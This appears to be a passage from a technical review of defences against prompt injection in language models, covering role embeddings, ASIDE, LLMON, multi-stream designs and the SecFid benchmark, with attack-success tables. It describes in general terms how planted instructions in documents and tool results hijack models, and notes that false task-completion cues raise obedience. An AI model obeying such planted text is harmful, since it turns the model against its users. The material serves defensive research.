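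Role embeddings mark every token, not just the edges of a message. Panickssery and Ackerman (2025), in *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, added one vector to each token from the user and another to each token from the assistant. They tested this on Llama 3 with an attack in which the user's message contains a long invented conversation where the assistant behaves badly. The more examples of bad behavior it contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. If *L* is the negative log-likelihood of a bad reply after *n* examples, then roughly

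> log L = a − b·log n

A lower *L* means a bad reply is more likely. Ordinary training against such attacks raises *a* but leaves *b* unchanged, so an attacker can compensate by adding examples. Suppose *L* is 4 after one example. If *b* is 0.3, *L* falls to about 1 after 100 examples, but if *b* is 0.15, it falls only to about 2. For a one-token reply, the probability of the bad reply would be 37% in the first case and 14% in the second.

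Training with the role vectors lowered *b* more than the same training without them, and the vectors worked best when Panickssery and Ackerman added them at nearly every layer. But the researchers didn't test whether the model got better at recognizing who wrote the invented conversation. The vectors also made the model worse at continuing harmless number sequences, so they may have weakened its ability to learn any pattern from its context, including patterns unrelated to authorship. The researchers think using the vectors from the start of instruction tuning might avoid this side effect.

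ASIDE rotates each data token's vector by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time, so the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Text in a document can't reproduce this rotation, just as it can't reproduce the gap in position numbers that Wang and colleagues proposed.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) puts every instruction, document and tool result in a block with a type and an identifier, and marks the edges of each block with special tokens. A separate execution block specifies which instruction to follow and which data to use. In Ruth's case, it would identify her request as the instruction and Tom's email as the data. Any other instruction in the context has no authority, regardless of its wording or position.

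Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replaced the single token sequence with parallel streams for the system message, the user's input and the assistant's reply. At each step, the model can read a new token from each input stream while it writes its reply. Each stream has its own position numbers, and every token has a learned vector that identifies its stream.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. BIPIA and StruQ plant instructions in text the model has to process, and ASB plants them in an agent's tool results. ISE is the older method that adds a learned vector to each data token.

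| Design | Model | Test | Ordinary format | New design | Did researchers measure attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISE | Llama 3.1 8B | BIPIA (text) | 13.6 | 11.0 | Yes, with probes |
| ISE | Llama 3.1 8B | StruQ | 43.3 | 42.1 | Yes, with probes |
| ASIDE | Llama 3.1 8B | BIPIA (text) | 13.6 | 4.1 | Yes, with probes |
| ASIDE | Llama 3.1 8B | StruQ | 43.3 | 41.3 | Yes, with probes |
| ASIDE | Qwen3 8B | StruQ | 47.0 | 8.1 | Yes, with probes |
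| Separate streams | Qwen2.5-7B | StruQ | 76.0 | 42.2 | No |
| Separate streams | Qwen3-4B | StruQ | 80.7 | 41.9 | No |
| LLMON | Granite 4.1 3B | ASB | 99.2 | 5.6 | No, only attention |
| LLMON | Granite 4.1 8B | ASB | 52.8 | 3.1 | No, only attention |

Training and baselines differ between studies, so we can't use the table to rank the designs. The result for ASIDE on Qwen3 8B is also uncertain, because the baseline's attack rate varied widely between training runs.

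Zverev and colleagues trained probes to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. With the ordinary format, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ISE, they were perfect at the first layer but dropped to about the ordinary level later on. With ASIDE, they were perfect from the start and remained the most accurate at later layers. ASIDE also lowered attack success more than ISE did, which suggests that the source has to remain easy to identify throughout the model. But this isn't sufficient, because in Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, the probes identified the source very well and the model still followed 41.3% of the StruQ attacks, only two percentage points fewer than with the ordinary format.

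Another experiment with ASIDE comes closest to changing only the perceived source. On 1,000 examples, Zverev and colleagues kept the text unchanged but gave the planted words the vectors of instructions instead of data. The model then obeyed them almost twice as often. The words and their position were identical, so the change in vectors must have caused the increase. However, the model had learned in training to use these vectors as a source signal, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models rely on anything similar.

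The results for separate streams are harder to attribute to a single cause because Su and colleagues changed the position numbers, the vectors and the order of reading all at once. They also delivered every attack through the user's stream, so we don't know how well a separate stream for documents would work. Streams hardly helped in the game Gandalf, where attempts to extract a secret succeeded at least 95% of the time with either format.

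LLMON lowered attack rates the most, but a model can follow a pointer to the right instruction without tracking who wrote each part of the text. In prompts with several competing instructions, Shbita and colleagues found that 87% of the attention to instructions at layer 28 of the 3B model went to the right one, compared with 38% in the ordinary model. They note that this is only a correlation. The training also included 130,000 examples with planted instructions and a final stage that rewarded the model for ignoring them, so the format may not account for all of the improvement. Against a wider set of attacks in documents, the two models still failed 15% and 20% of the time.

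### Obeying, processing or ignoring

A design can also lower attack success without improving how the model reads its sources. Suppose Ruth asks for a translation of Tom's email, and somebody has added a line addressed to the assistant. The assistant should translate that line along with the rest. If it omits the line, the attack still fails, so the attack success rate is the same whether the translation is complete or missing a sentence.

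*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys planted text, processes it as data or ignores it. In one task, the model lists the universities named in a document, and the planted text is a question that mentions another university. A model that obeys the text answers the question, one that processes it as data adds the university to the list, and one that ignores it leaves the university out. The benchmark's 1,168 examples also include counting, translation and editing.

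Security is the share of outputs that don't carry out the planted instruction, and fidelity is the share that don't ignore it. None of the 48 configurations did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. Claude Opus 4.6 had 67.7% fidelity and 85.2% security, and Gemini 3 Flash had 90.4% fidelity and 63.4% security.

The next table shows how four defenses changed Llama 3.1 8B. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the real instruction over answers to the planted one, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. The last column is 100% minus the processed and ignored outputs. A model can both process a planted instruction and obey it, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

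| Version | Obeyed | Processed | Ignored | Neither processed nor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 49.1 | 50.2 | 7.7 | 42.1 |
| ISE | 14.0 | 53.6 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| ASIDE | 5.7 | 39.6 | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 | 8.6 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 67.0 | 26.1 | 6.9 |

Attacks succeed almost equally often against SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore the planted text twice as often as SecAlign did. On the examples where the undefended model had obeyed the planted text, SecAlign led to correct processing 54.0% of the time and DefensiveTokens 26.8%.

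ASIDE made the model much less obedient, but the model also processed planted text less often than with no defense. More than a third of its outputs fit neither category, which can mean a refusal or an incoherent answer. Zverev and colleagues trained models without prior instruction tuning on a fairly small dataset, so if the version in this test had similar training, weaker general ability could explain some of these failures. Even so, a clearer source signal doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the text well.

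The form of the planted text affected which error the models made. They obeyed plain questions 12.0% of the time, but 37.0% of the time when the surrounding text falsely indicated that the task was already finished. They ignored the text more often, in 28% to 30% of cases, when it contained an open attempt to override the real instruction. We would expect this if false signs of a boundary cause models to misidentify the source, while familiar attack wording leads them to treat the text as an attack. In the editing task, moving the planted text from the start of a document to the middle lowered obedience by 33 points, perhaps because it then looked like part of the document.

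The same problem appears when agents use tools. In 252 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed a planted instruction, but their fidelity scores were only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively. A high fidelity score wouldn't prove that a model had attributed the text correctly either, since a model can translate every sentence of an email without representing who wrote it.

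Ignoring suspicious text is sometimes the right choice. Hermon and colleagues show that if an application must either keep or drop a passage, it should drop it when the probability that the passage is unsafe exceeds

> cost of losing harmless text ÷ (cost of losing harmless text + cost of obeying an attack)

The threshold is 1% if a hijacked payment would be 99 times as bad as a missing sentence, and 50% if the two are equally bad. But a model that can process a command without obeying it doesn't have to make this choice. The researchers trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B further, rewarding it most for processing planted text and least for obeying it. On editing, which this training did not include, the model processed 80.6% of planted text, up from 43.2%, and obeyed it less than 1% of the time. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody has tested whether this improvement survives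 an attacker who adapts to the model.
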